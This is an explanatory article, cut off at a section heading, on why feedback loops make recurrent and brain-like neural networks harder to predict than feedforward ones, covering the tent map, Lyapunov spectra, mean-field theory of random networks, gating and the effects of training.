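# Why feedback loops make recurrent and brain-like networks hard to predict, compared with feedforward deep learning models

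## What a feedback loop adds to a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that combines many small units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs suit a task. In a feedforward network, such as most image classifiers, signals pass once through a fixed sequence of layers. In a recurrent network, some outputs return as inputs at the next step, which creates a feedback loop. The brain also has many feedback loops.

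A feedback loop turns a network into a dynamical system, one whose current state determines its next state. Mathematicians developed the theory of such systems to study pendulums, weather and animal populations. The theory explains much of why recurrent networks are hard to predict, and shows where feedforward networks have the same problem.

### Layers, loops and unrolling

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer as three operations in a row: multiply the list of inputs by a matrix of weights, add a list of constants, and apply an activation function to the result. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x), which returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. A feedforward network with L layers is then a chain of functions:

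y = f_L(… f_2(f_1(x)) …)

The designer chooses L before any input arrives, so every input goes through the same number of layers.

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its state, from one step to the next. With x(t) now standing for the state at step t and u(t) for whatever arrives from outside, the rule is

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)).

The sequence of states x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on is the network's trajectory. F can be an ordinary feedforward layer. In Bollig's version, one layer takes the old state and the new input and returns the new state, and another layer reads an output from that state. The only addition to a feedforward network is the connection that feeds the state back in.

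A recurrent network that runs for T steps can be unrolled into a feedforward network by drawing each step as a separate set of layers. The result is a chain of T identical copies with no feedback loop. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, point out that a feedforward network is also a recurrent network whose return connections all have weight zero. They add that a recurrent network small enough to fit in a skull or a phone may unroll into a feedforward network far too deep to build.

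A network with two neurons is enough to show what a feedback loop changes, even if every finite run of the loop has a feedforward equivalent.

### Two neurons and a doubling error

Take the function

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

for inputs between 0 and 1. Up to 0.5 the second neuron is silent and the output is 2x. Above 0.5 the output is 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which is why mathematicians call it the tent map. Every output lies between 0 and 1 and so can serve as the next input. Feeding it back gives a recurrent network with no outside input, x(t+1) = T(x(t)).

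*Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (Chatziafratis, Panageas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trajectory that starts at 2/9, goes to 4/9, then 8/9, then back to 2/9, and repeats this cycle forever. We can compare it with a second trajectory that starts one ten-millionth higher.

| Step | Start at 2/9 | Start at 2/9 + 0.0000001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
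| 0 | 0.2222222 | 0.2222223 | 0.0000001 |
| 10 | 0.4444444 | 0.4443420 | 0.0001024 |
| 20 | 0.8888889 | 0.9937465 | 0.1048576 |
| 23 | 0.8888889 | 0.0500281 | 0.8388608 |
| 24 | 0.2222222 | 0.1000562 | 0.1221660 |

One pass through the network at most doubles the difference between two values, and exactly doubles it when both lie on the same side of 0.5. A single doubling is harmless, but 23 of them multiply the difference by 2²³, or 8,388,608, so a difference of 10⁻⁷ grows to 0.84 on an interval only 1 wide. At step 24 the gap shrinks, because the two values were by then on opposite slopes of the tent. From then on, the size of the gap carries no useful information about the start.

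The same arithmetic gives the number of steps that can be forecast. Each step loses one binary digit of information about the starting point, so a starting point measured to within 10⁻⁷, or about 23 binary digits, allows a forecast of about 23 steps. Measuring it ten million times more precisely, to within 10⁻¹⁴, would add only about 23 more.

The table uses exact fractions because ordinary computer arithmetic is unreliable over long runs. Each doubling shifts a number's binary digits one place to the left, and a computer stores only a limited number of digits, so they eventually run out. Li (2018) proved in *When Chaos Meets Computers* that in standard double precision every trajectory of the tent map ends at 0, after about 54 steps on average. A test on 1,000 random starts gave an average of 54.03. *Computing Economic Chaos* (2022) gives a small example using an imaginary machine with five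 binary digits. Starting from 0.4, the exact trajectory alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 forever, but the machine produces 0.375, 0.75, 0.5, 1, 0. A simulation that settles down is therefore weak evidence that the network itself would.

Unrolling the loop into 23 stacked copies of the two-neuron layer gives a feedforward network with 46 ReLU neurons. This network computes the same function as 23 steps of the loop, so it also turns a difference of 10⁻⁷ into 0.84. The function's graph is a sawtooth with 8,388,608 straight pieces. Telgarsky's *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) used this construction to show what depth makes possible. By the count in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026), a network with a single hidden layer would need at least 8,388,607 neurons to compute the same function.

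The extreme sensitivity comes from repeating the step, so a deep enough feedforward network has it too. But the feedforward network has a fixed number of steps and can multiply a difference by at most 2²³, so anyone who can measure the input finely enough can predict the output. With the loop, halving the initial difference makes only one more step predictable, and the number of steps has no limit.

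Only some real systems run for a number of steps known in advance. A recurrent network usually processes a sentence one word per step, so, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) observes, the length of the input gives the number of steps before the network runs. One pass through a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, goes through between 6 and about 100 layers, according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026). However, a language model that takes its own text as input repeats that pass in a loop, and a brain keeps running until death.

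### The vocabulary of long-run behaviour

When a loop can run indefinitely, it is useful to ask where its trajectories end up. The simplest end state is a fixed point, which the network maps to itself. The tent map has two fixed points, 0 and 2/3. A trajectory that starts exactly at 2/3 stays there, but one that starts slightly away from it moves farther away because each step doubles the distance.

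Other networks have fixed points that pull. Consider two neurons with states v and w:

v(t+1) = tanh(2v(t) + u(t)), w(t+1) = 0.5·w(t)

Here tanh is a smooth activation function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and u is an outside input, set to zero for now. Any starting point with v above 0 ends near (0.96, 0), and any starting point with v below 0 ends near (−0.96, 0). Each of these end states is an attractor, a state or set of states toward which nearby trajectories move. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead to it. Here, each basin is one half of the plane.

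The fixed point at (0, 0), between the two basins, is a saddle point, which means that trajectories approach it along some directions and move away from it along others. Here they approach along w, on the line v = 0, and move away along v. That line is also the border between the basins. This arrangement is common in larger networks. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) describes an algorithm that finds basin borders in trained recurrent networks by tracing a saddle's inward directions backwards.

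Whether a fixed point attracts or repels nearby states depends on its Jacobian, the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in the state on the next state. At the saddle, the Jacobian multiplies a small change in v by 2 and a small change in w by 0.5. Its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is therefore 2. At either attractor, the factors are about 0.17 and 0.5, so the spectral radius is 0.5. When the spectral radius at a fixed point is below 1, small disturbances eventually die out.

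A disturbance that eventually fades can grow first. Suppose the Jacobian has rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5). Its spectral radius is 0.5, yet a disturbance of size 1 in the second coordinate produces one of size 10 in the first coordinate at the next step, before both fade. If 10 is enough to push the state over a basin border, the small spectral radius does not ensure that the network returns to its original attractor.

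For trajectories that never settle, the Jacobian changes from step to step, and the relevant quantity is the product of all the Jacobians along the way. The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which that product stretches a small difference. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, writes it as a limit:

λ = lim (1/m) · ln(stretch after m steps), as m goes to infinity

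This is the formula for steps of unit length. A network has one exponent for each dimension of its state, and at late times the largest governs the growth of almost any small difference. For the tent map, the stretch after m steps is 2^m, so λ = ln 2, or about 0.69. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the standard criterion for chaos, which is bounded motion with at least one positive Lyapunov exponent. The motion must be bounded to exclude rules like x(t+1) = 2x(t), which also doubles every difference but has trajectories that run off to infinity and are easy to predict.

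A small change in a network's weights can cause a bifurcation, which is a change in the kind of long-run behaviour. Chatziafratis and colleagues consider the tent map as the network μ·ReLU(x) − 2μ·ReLU(x − 0.5), where the slope μ is an adjustable weight. The weights at μ = 0.99 and μ = 1.01 round to the same whole numbers, but the networks' long-run behaviour differs. At μ = 0.99, every trajectory converges to 0. At μ = 1.01, only the end points, 0 and 1, still lead to 0. All other trajectories end up in a narrow band between 0.49995 and 0.505, where typical ones move chaotically.

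Contraction, the opposite of chaos, means that any two trajectories under the same input approach each other at a guaranteed rate. The rule x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + u(t) is contracting because the difference between two trajectories halves at every step, whatever the input. The tent map also becomes contracting if its height is reduced enough. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* shows that composing a tent of at most half the original height with itself only rescales it, adding no new oscillations. At a quarter of the original height, the 23 steps that increased a difference of 10⁻⁷ to 0.84 would shrink it to about 10⁻¹⁴.

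### How much error a layer can pass on

The doubling argument works for any network. Suppose a layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most K. Mathematicians call K a Lipschitz bound. Chain several layers and the bounds multiply:

‖error out‖ ≤ K_1 · K_2 · … · K_L · ‖error in‖

A feedforward network can amplify a difference between two inputs by at most a fixed factor, however large. If one step of a recurrent network can amplify a difference by at most K, then t steps can amplify it by at most K^t. Keeping K below 1 is the simplest way to guarantee contraction, because this bound then shrinks toward zero. If K is above 1, the bound grows without limit as the run continues.

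The product is an upper bound, and for real networks it is often too high to be useful. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers with 145 million parameters while keeping the weights within set limits. The version that matched an ordinary model's accuracy of 39.4% at predicting internet text had a bound of 10²⁶⁴. On a batch of 393,000 tokens (the word fragments such models read), the largest number inside that network was 160, so it operated far from its worst case. Forcing the bound below 10 cut accuracy to about 21%. The tent map is unusual because its trajectories can reach the bound exactly, as the row for step 23 shows.

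Feedforward networks are often fragile, although a large bound does not prove that a particular network is. Adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberate changes that flip the output. Albarghouthi cites a lightly vandalized stop sign that a self-driving car can miss. Storm, Linander and Bec (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, treated layers as time steps and computed how fast small changes to the input grow. They found that the regions a network assigns to different classes are separated by ridges of high sensitivity, where a small change can alter the answer. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers, each right about 45% of the time on clean images. The one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy under attack than the one with a bound of 7,618.8.

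Feedforward models contain no feedback loop, but their training is one, because each update computes new weights from the previous ones. The weights therefore follow a trajectory, and *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) establishes that this process can have riddled basins. In a riddled basin, every starting point that leads to one outcome has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere, so no finite precision in the initial weights guarantees which outcome training will reach. This limit applies to training, and once training stops, the network's function is fixed and each pass through it is short.

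### Four senses of "hard to predict"

People may mean different things by "unpredictable", and a network can be unpredictable in one sense but easy to predict in the others.

*Sensitivity* means that small differences grow. It is the only reason forecasts of the tent map fail, since the rule is known completely but nobody knows the starting value to infinitely many digits. The map's long-term averages are still predictable, because almost every trajectory spends equal time in equal parts of the interval and so lies below 0.5 half the time. Durstewitz and colleagues argue that in many practical settings such long-term statistics matter more than the exact path.

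*History dependence* means that the same input can give different outputs depending on the past. If neurons v and w from the earlier example both start at 0 and the network receives a single pulse, u = 1 for one step, the state v jumps to 0.76 and then climbs to 0.96, where it stays. A pulse of −1 sends it to −0.96 instead. A thousand steps later, the input is zero in both cases, but the outputs are still opposite. This is not chaos, because both attractors absorb small disturbances. An observer who can read the state can easily predict the output, but one who sees only the current input can only guess. A feedforward network with fixed weights and no randomness has no history dependence unless someone includes the past in its input.

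A *regime change* occurs when a small change in a parameter alters the kind of behaviour the network shows, as when μ goes from 0.99 to 1.01. Testing the network on one side of a bifurcation may tell us very little about how it behaves on the other. This is most dangerous when the parameters drift or training changes them.

Finally, there is *intractability*, where no practical procedure can determine what the network will do, even if its weights and starting state are known exactly. If the question is whether the network will ever enter some forbidden region, running it to find out may take forever. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that no algorithm can answer every question of this form for ReLU networks that are only four neurons wide and are applied to their own output with no limit on the number of steps.

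Sensitivity and intractability are easy to confuse, but the tent map is sensitive and still tractable when its starting state is an exactly known fraction. If that fraction has denominator q, every later state is also a fraction with denominator q. Only q + 1 such fractions lie between 0 and 1, so the trajectory must begin to repeat within q + 1 steps, and a short calculation then gives its entire future.

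### What makes a network brain-like

A feedback loop is only one of the features that distinguish brains from feedforward models. Four of these features affect how hard a network is to predict, and few artificial networks have all four.

Feedback in the brain is dense. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe cycles within local circuits of the primate visual cortex and connections between areas that mostly run in both directions. Biological neurons also take time to respond, even to a still image, so the state of a chain of them changes from moment to moment even without feedback.

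Biological neurons also communicate largely in spikes, brief all-or-nothing pulses that a neuron fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. A tiny difference in voltage can therefore determine whether a neuron fires. The Lyapunov exponent can miss this sensitivity because it measures only infinitesimal differences. Clark notes that some spiking networks show "stable chaos", in which infinitesimal disturbances die out but the effects of removing a single spike do not.

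Excitatory neurons make their targets more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely to. In a balanced network, the excitatory and inhibitory currents into each cell are both large and nearly cancel, so the fluctuating difference between them drives the cell. A modest change in one current can therefore change that difference a lot.

The last feature is continuing plasticity, which means that the connections change while the network runs. The rule F is then no longer fixed, and the network's own activity can carry it across a bifurcation. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) studies this in a recurrent network that stores memories as attractors and strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Learning changes the attractors and their basins, and saddles lie exactly on the basin borders. A network that keeps learning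 may therefore compute a different function after it has been tested, whereas a typical language model keeps its weights fixed while it generates text.

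## Chaos in randomly connected recurrent networks

The tent map is chaotic because its weights have just the right sizes, but a large recurrent network can be chaotic even when every weight is drawn at random. In *Chaos in random neural networks* (1988), the physicists Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers found that chaos appears in such a network once the weights are strong enough. Neuroscientists have long used the network's chaotic phase to model spontaneous activity in the cortex, as Clark notes.

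### Why silence becomes unstable

The network has N neurons. Neuron i has a state x_i, which stands for its total input current, and it sends the firing rate tanh(x_i) to the others. Negative rates are an idealisation that keeps the mathematics symmetric. The states change continuously:

dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j J_ij·tanh(x_j)

The first term pulls each state back toward zero, and the time this takes, the relaxation time, is the unit of time throughout. The second term is the feedback. J_ij is the weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance g²/N. Nothing else is random, and no input arrives from outside. A simulation on a computer advances the network in short steps of length δ,

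x_i(t+δ) = (1−δ)·x_i(t) + δ·Σ_j J_ij·tanh(x_j(t)),

which is a recurrent network of the kind already described.

Dividing the variance by N keeps the total input to a neuron at about the same size however many neurons there are. That leaves the coupling strength g as the only parameter that matters in a large network.

If every x_i is 0, the network stays silent, so silence is a fixed point. Near it, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, and a small disturbance follows the linear rule dx/dt = (J − I)x, where I is the identity matrix. Each eigenvalue μ of J corresponds to a pattern of activity that grows or decays at the rate Re(μ) − 1. According to the circular law, a theorem about large random matrices, the eigenvalues of J spread evenly over a disc of radius g in the complex plane. The largest real part is therefore close to g, and the largest growth rate is about g − 1. Every small disturbance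 dies out when g is below 1, but some grow when g is above 1. At g = 1.3, about 6.4% of the disc lies to the right of 1, so a network of 4,096 neurons has roughly 260 directions in which small disturbances from silence grow.

This growth has to stop because tanh levels off. The slope of tanh at a neuron's current state, called the neuron's gain, is 1 when the neuron is silent and falls toward 0 as the state moves away from zero, so a strongly active neuron passes on very little of a small disturbance. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), recounting the 1988 work in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, report that in the limit of large N the only stable solution above g = 1 is chaotic, so the network does not settle into a new fixed point.

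### Replacing the network with one neuron

Thousands of coupled nonlinear equations have no general solution on paper. Sompolinsky and colleagues got around this with mean-field theory, which replaces the network by a single typical neuron. Stern, Sompolinsky and Abbott (2014), in *Dynamics of Random Neural Networks with Bistable Units*, lay out the reduction, which has four steps:

1. Call the feedback that reaches a neuron η(t). It is a sum of many small terms with random signs, so in a large network it behaves like a Gaussian random signal with mean 0.
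2. Work out how strongly η at one moment correlates with η a time τ later. The weights are independent, so the cross terms cancel on average. What remains is g²·C(τ), where C(τ) is the average over all neurons of tanh(x(t))·tanh(x(t+τ)).
3. Every neuron now receives the same kind of signal, so one equation can stand for all N of them: dx/dt = −x + η(t).
4. Demand consistency. The firing rate of this one neuron must have the same C(τ) that went into η. A computer can guess C(τ), generate many signals from it, run the neuron, measure the new C(τ), and repeat until the answer stops changing.

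The first step is difficult because a neuron's output travels around the network and comes back, so its input might depend on its own weights in a complicated way. Clark handles this with the cavity method, which adds one new neuron to an existing network. Before the addition, the activity of the existing neurons cannot depend on the new neuron's weights. The new neuron does disturb the others, but the resulting feedback to it is of order 1/√N, which is negligible when N is large.

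For this model the consistency condition reduces to one equation for the autocorrelation of the state, Δ(τ) = ⟨x(t)·x(t+τ)⟩:

Δ''(τ) = Δ(τ) − g²·C(τ)

Below g = 1, the only solution is the silent one. Just above g = 1, Engelken and colleagues give the solution as approximately (g−1)·sech((g−1)τ/√3), a bump that decays to zero on both sides. The fluctuations are therefore small and slow near the threshold, lasting about 17 relaxation times at g = 1.1.

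Although η looks like noise, the full network is deterministic once its weights are fixed. η represents the input from all the other neurons, whose states the reduced equation no longer tracks. The theory can therefore predict the size and speed of a neuron's fluctuations, but not the next fluctuation.

To find out whether the fluctuations are chaotic, we can apply the same theory to two copies of the network with identical weights and slightly different starting states. The rate at which the copies separate is the largest Lyapunov exponent. In the 1988 calculation, this exponent equals −1 + √(1−E), where E is the lowest energy of a quantum particle in a potential built from the autocorrelation of the gains. *Full Lyapunov Spectra of Random Neural Networks, Part I* (Wang and Dai, 2026) gives the exponent for three coupling strengths, and we can convert these values into forecasting times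 by division.

| g | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Time for an error to grow tenfold | Time for an error to grow ten-millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.0119 | 193 | 1,352 |
| 1.5 | 0.0467 | 49 | 345 |
| 2.5 | 0.1758 | 13 | 92 |

The times are measured in units of the relaxation time. If that is 10 milliseconds, as in one simulation by Engelken and colleagues, an initial error of one part in ten million makes the forecast useless after about 14 seconds at g = 1.2 and 0.9 seconds at g = 2.5. Just above the threshold, the exponent grows as the square of g − 1, so a weakly chaotic network can stay predictable for a long time.

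### How many directions are unstable

The largest exponent is only one of N, and Engelken and colleagues computed all of them numerically. They followed N small disturbances along a simulated network's trajectory and regularly reset them to be perpendicular and of equal length. Without the resets, all the disturbances would soon line up with the fastest-growing direction. The average stretching between resets gives the exponents.

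They found that the list of exponents, from largest to smallest, traces the same curve whatever the size of the network. If a network of 1,000 neurons has 20 positive exponents, one of 2,000 neurons has about 40. This proportionality is called extensive chaos. Physicists expect it in a fluid, where distant regions hardly affect one another and each adds some instability. It is more surprising in these networks, because every neuron is connected to every other.

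The spectrum also gives two quantities that a forecaster needs. The first is the entropy rate, which under mild conditions is the sum of the positive exponents. It measures how quickly differences between starting states that were too small to detect become detectable. For the tent map, it is one bit per step. In a random network the rate is proportional to N, so tracking a network twice as large requires twice as much information per second. But the forecasting times in the table stay about the same, because the largest exponent barely changes once the network is large.

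The other quantity, the attractor dimension, is estimated as the dimension at which stretching and shrinking balance. The calculation adds the exponents from the largest downward, stops before the sum becomes negative, and then counts the fraction of the next exponent that would bring the sum to zero. If the first exponents are 0.3, 0 and −0.5, the first two add to 0.3, and 0.3/0.5 of the third would cancel that sum, so the dimension is 2 + 0.6 = 2.6. Engelken and colleagues found that the dimension peaks at less than a tenth of the number of neurons, N, in continuous-time networks, so the activity of 1,000 neurons stays on an attractor with fewer than 100 dimensions.

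In principle, then, far fewer than N numbers could describe the state of the network. Finding them is hard because the attractor is curved and folded. Principal component analysis, the usual tool, looks for flat directions, and Engelken and colleagues got different results when they applied it to the states x and to the firing rates tanh(x). Even a dimension of 50 is far too high for forecasting by analogy, which means waiting until the network comes close to a state it visited before and assuming that it will do the same again. On a 50-dimensional attractor, halving the distance to the closest earlier state takes about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, times as much data. Measuring a few critical neurons more carefully would not help much either, because by the measure Engelken and colleagues used, the fastest-growing disturbance involves about a third of all the neurons at any moment, and the set of neurons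 changes over time.

Stronger weights add unstable directions only up to a point. As g rises, more neurons sit on the flat parts of tanh, where their gain is near zero, and the dimension eventually falls. The average of all N exponents is −1 at every g, so stretching in some directions always comes with strong shrinking in others. The one-tenth limit applies only to continuous time. When Engelken and colleagues lengthened the time step, as in the recurrent networks common in machine learning, both the dimension and the entropy rate rose strongly.

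### The spectrum derived from theory

Engelken and colleagues had measured the spectrum, but nobody could calculate it except in special cases. The 1988 paper had listed the "evaluation of the whole distribution of Lyapunov exponents" as an open problem. Clark, who had assumed the problem was intractable, solved it in October 2026 with two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra worked alone for 100 minutes to produce the first derivation, in a session where it had already derived other results about random networks. Clark then worked with both models toward a simpler derivation, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code.

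The simpler derivation counts the exponents below a chosen value s. Multiplying the Jacobian at every step by e^(−δs) lowers each exponent by s, so the exponents that were below s become negative and correspond to shrinking directions. To count these directions, Clark considers a small kick to the network at one moment and looks for a response that fades both forward and backward in time. The part of the kick along shrinking directions fades going forward, so it must appear after the kick, while the part along growing directions fades going backward and must appear before it. The matrix that maps the kick to the response just after it therefore keeps only the shrinking directions, and its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) counts them. The cavity method then reduces this calculation to one neuron, as it does for the activity.

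The result agrees closely with simulations of 4,096 neurons. Clark derives it with a physicist's level of rigor, assuming that the order in which two limits are taken does not affect the result. Wang and Dai, working with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, reached overlapping results at about the same time by a different method. Their predicted curves differed from simulated ones by less than 0.018, measured as a fraction of all the exponents.

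Wang and Dai also tested whether a snapshot of the network is enough to count its unstable directions. They recorded how the gains changed over time at g = 1.3, then applied the same gains to small disturbances at three times the speed, leaving the weights unchanged. The replay had the same mix of Jacobians at any single moment and the same average exponent, but the average number of positive exponents in a system of 4,096 neurons fell from 10.0 to 2.5. Both numbers are far below the roughly 260 growing directions around the silent resting state. Anyone who checks a network's stability only at isolated moments, or only at its resting state, can therefore badly misjudge how unstable it is.

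A neuron in a chaotic network can still be predictable from its own past. *Predictable Mean-Field Chaos in Random Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yadav, Shaidurov and Kadmon, 2026) shows that, in the mean-field limit, this depends on the activation function. With the error function, whose graph looks much like that of tanh, the neuron's exact past determines its entire future. With tanh, new information keeps arriving that the neuron's past does not contain. The difference comes from how quickly the neuron's fluctuations weaken as frequency increases. If they weaken exponentially or faster, the signal is so smooth that its past can be continued in only one way.

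Perfect prediction requires a perfect record. Yadav and colleagues find that when the record resolves p independent features of the past, the forecast reaches a time proportional to log p. As in the tent map, much better measurement therefore lengthens the forecast only a little, although this forecaster does not need to know the weights or see any other neuron.

### Changing the weights, the neurons and the input

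The 1988 model assumes Gaussian weights, very simple neurons and no input. Each assumption affects when chaos starts, and some also affect whether a test could detect it.

Synapses in the brain have a wider spread of strengths than a Gaussian distribution allows, with a few very strong connections among many weak ones. Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025), in *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, drew weights from such heavy-tailed distributions. For infinitely many neurons, mean-field theory implies that silence is unstable at every coupling strength. In finite networks, they found a sharp threshold in coupling strength below which silence is stable. This threshold drops only as a power of 1/ln N, where N is the number of neurons, so even very large networks are far from the infinite limit. Above the threshold, the largest Lyapunov exponent rises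 slowly, and the attractor has fewer dimensions than in a Gaussian network. The threshold also varies considerably between random draws of the weights, especially in small networks, so it is harder to predict from the weight distribution than in the Gaussian case.

Many trained recurrent networks contain gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes for itself and uses to multiply other signals. Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, added two kinds to the random model. An update gate controls how quickly a neuron changes its state. If it acts almost like a switch, many directions become very slow. In the limit of a perfect switch, chaos starts at a coupling strength of 6.2 instead of 2, and in between the network can hold a memory of its input for a long time. (The threshold without a sharp gate is 2 because the output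 gates are half open at silence.)

An output gate controls how strongly a neuron affects the others, and it can make chaos appear abruptly. When this gate is sensitive enough and the coupling strength is between about 1.63 and 2, the network has both a stable silent state and chaotic activity. The largest Lyapunov exponent of that activity is positive as soon as the activity appears, rather than rising gradually from zero. Nudging the silent network and checking that it recovers would not reveal the chaos. In a finite network the chaos eventually dies away, but it lasts longer when there are more neurons.

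Feedback from a unit to itself can also produce chaos that lasts a long time but eventually ends. In the network that Stern and colleagues studied, each unit represents a cluster of neurons that excite one another, which is modeled as a connection of strength s from the unit to itself. At g = 3, activity is permanently chaotic when s is below about 1.13. Above that value, the network has a huge number of stable fixed points and eventually settles into one of them, but the time this takes grows exponentially with N. In a large network, temporary chaos could therefore be indistinguishable from permanent chaos for a very long time.

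External input usually makes these networks less chaotic. Engelken and colleagues gave each neuron its own rapidly varying signal and replayed the same signals from different starting states. Stronger signals lowered the largest Lyapunov exponent, the entropy rate and the dimension. They push more neurons onto the flat parts of tanh and break up the temporal correlations that help disturbances grow. With strong enough input, almost all starting states converge to the same trajectory. That trajectory still looks irregular, but anyone who has recorded the input can reproduce it without knowing the network's starting state.

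Input does not always calm a network. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that a constant input can push a silent network into strong chaos near the sudden onset of chaos that output gates cause. The same input calmed an already chaotic network with a higher coupling strength.

### Random weights in feedforward networks

Deep feedforward networks also start with random weights and have their own ordered and chaotic phases. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole et al., 2016) described these phases, and *Deep information propagation* (Schoenholz et al., 2017) examined their effect on training. The analysis treats layers as time steps and follows two different inputs through the network. The two signals become more alike from layer to layer when the weights are small, while small differences between them grow when the weights are large. According to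 a summary by Xie and colleagues, the similarity between the signals approaches a fixed value exponentially fast in both phases, whatever the inputs were. Deep layers then carry little information about the input, which makes the network hard to train. Information travels much deeper close to the border between the phases.

Redrawing the weights of a random recurrent network at every step turns it into a deep feedforward network. Xie and colleagues use this replacement in their calculations, and for wide networks with Gaussian weights it gives the same threshold for chaos, a weight variance of 1/N. Reusing the weights also makes little difference to how fast small errors grow, at least in a large network that runs in full steps (δ = 1). Engelken and colleagues report that successive Jacobians in such a network are nearly uncorrelated, so an error should grow about as much per step as it would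 per layer with fresh weights.

In this setting, feedback therefore adds little to the growth of small errors beyond removing the limit on the number of steps. However, a recurrent network applies the same function at every step, and fixed points, cycles and basins of attraction exist only because of this repetition. A feedforward network with fresh weights at each layer applies a different function each time.

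In *On Scrambling Phenomena for Randomly Initialized Recurrent Networks*, Chatziafratis, Sanford and colleagues (2022) show how much this reuse of weights matters. They started from a feedforward network that produces a sawtooth like the one from the unrolled tent map. Most of the teeth disappeared when they added small random errors to each layer's weights independently, but the teeth survived when they added errors to the loop's weights, so that every pass had the same errors.

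They also proved that chaos can appear under the standard methods of choosing initial weights. Their network passes a single number x between 0 and 1 through a layer of k ReLU neurons with random thresholds, adds up the results with random weights, clips the sum to the range 0 to 1, and feeds the result back in as the next x. As x increases past each threshold, the slope of the unclipped sum changes by a random amount, so its graph resembles a random walk. If the graph climbs above 1 and later drops below 0, the clipped version rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0, much like the tent map. Such a function must have a cycle of length three, like the tent map's 2/9, 4/9, 8/9.

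Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous function of one variable with a cycle of length three also has cycles of every other length and an uncountable set of "scrambled" starting points. Trajectories from any two of these points repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart again. This property is called Li–Yorke chaos, and it is a different criterion from a positive Lyapunov exponent.

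The probability of chaos depends on the variance of the weights. For a layer of width k, the probability is at most 1/k when the variance is 1/(4k·log k). At 2/k, the value in the common He initialisation, Chatziafratis and colleagues prove that the probability stays above some positive constant however wide the layer is. If the variance times k grows without limit, the probability approaches 1. In the chaotic cases, the number of straight pieces in the graph of the network's function grows by a factor of about 1.62 per pass, reaching nearly two million after 30 passes. According to earlier work by Hanin and Rolnick that the paper cites, the number of pieces typically grows only in proportion to the number of neurons when each layer has its own random weights.

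The constant in the theorem is small, though. In samples of 10,000 very small random networks for each of five initialisation recipes, between 2.28% and 13.77% of the networks had a cycle of length three, depending on the recipe. These percentages may still overstate how often chaos would be observed, because a scrambled set can be so thin that a randomly chosen starting point almost never falls in it. The theorem shows that standard initialisation does not make recurrent networks safe from chaos, but it does not show that chaos is the usual outcome for a network whose state is a single number.

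### From random networks to trained ones

These results all concern untrained networks, and training can completely change a network's dynamics. Engelken and colleagues trained a chaotic random network of 200 neurons, with g = 1.5, to produce a sine wave. Afterwards its activity followed a simple cycle. The largest Lyapunov exponent was zero, as it must be for a steady oscillation, the entropy rate was zero, and the attractor had one dimension. A forecast of the trained network's behaviour based on the strength of its initial weights would have been wrong.

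The training method also affects how quickly a network recovers from disturbances. The same group used three algorithms to train networks of 500 neurons to produce an oscillation of changing frequency after an input pulse. Networks trained with one of these, full-FORCE, had a clearly more negative largest exponent than the others, so small disturbances died out faster. This difference might not be apparent from the outputs alone. Trained networks of this type also often have several attractors, so a large enough push can permanently change their behaviour even when the exponent is negative.

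Some features of the random model carry over to more realistic neurons. Engelken and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU and made the average connection inhibitory, so that feedback balanced a constant excitatory input. The network was still chaotic above a threshold, and its dimension and entropy rate again rose and then fell as the coupling became stronger. However, its neurons still produced smooth firing rates, whereas cortical neurons produce spikes.

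Randomness also makes the model's statistics easier to predict. In a large Gaussian network, g alone determines how strongly the neurons fluctuate, how long the fluctuations last and what the Lyapunov spectrum looks like, and almost every draw of the weights gives the same values. Someone who knows g can calculate, without simulating the network, how often a typical neuron will exceed a given level over a long run and how soon a forecast of its exact path will fail. Training removes this shortcut, because the weights are no longer independent draws from a known distribution. A trained network's statistics may be just as regular, but finding them requires measuring that particular network.

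## One extra spike in the cortex

Because cortical neurons communicate in spikes, the smallest disturbance one of them can pass to another is a single extra or missing spike. Testing directly whether that disturbance grows would mean running the same brain twice from the same state and adding a spike the second time. Nobody can do this with a living animal, but *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) estimates the result indirectly.

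### Twenty-eight spikes from one

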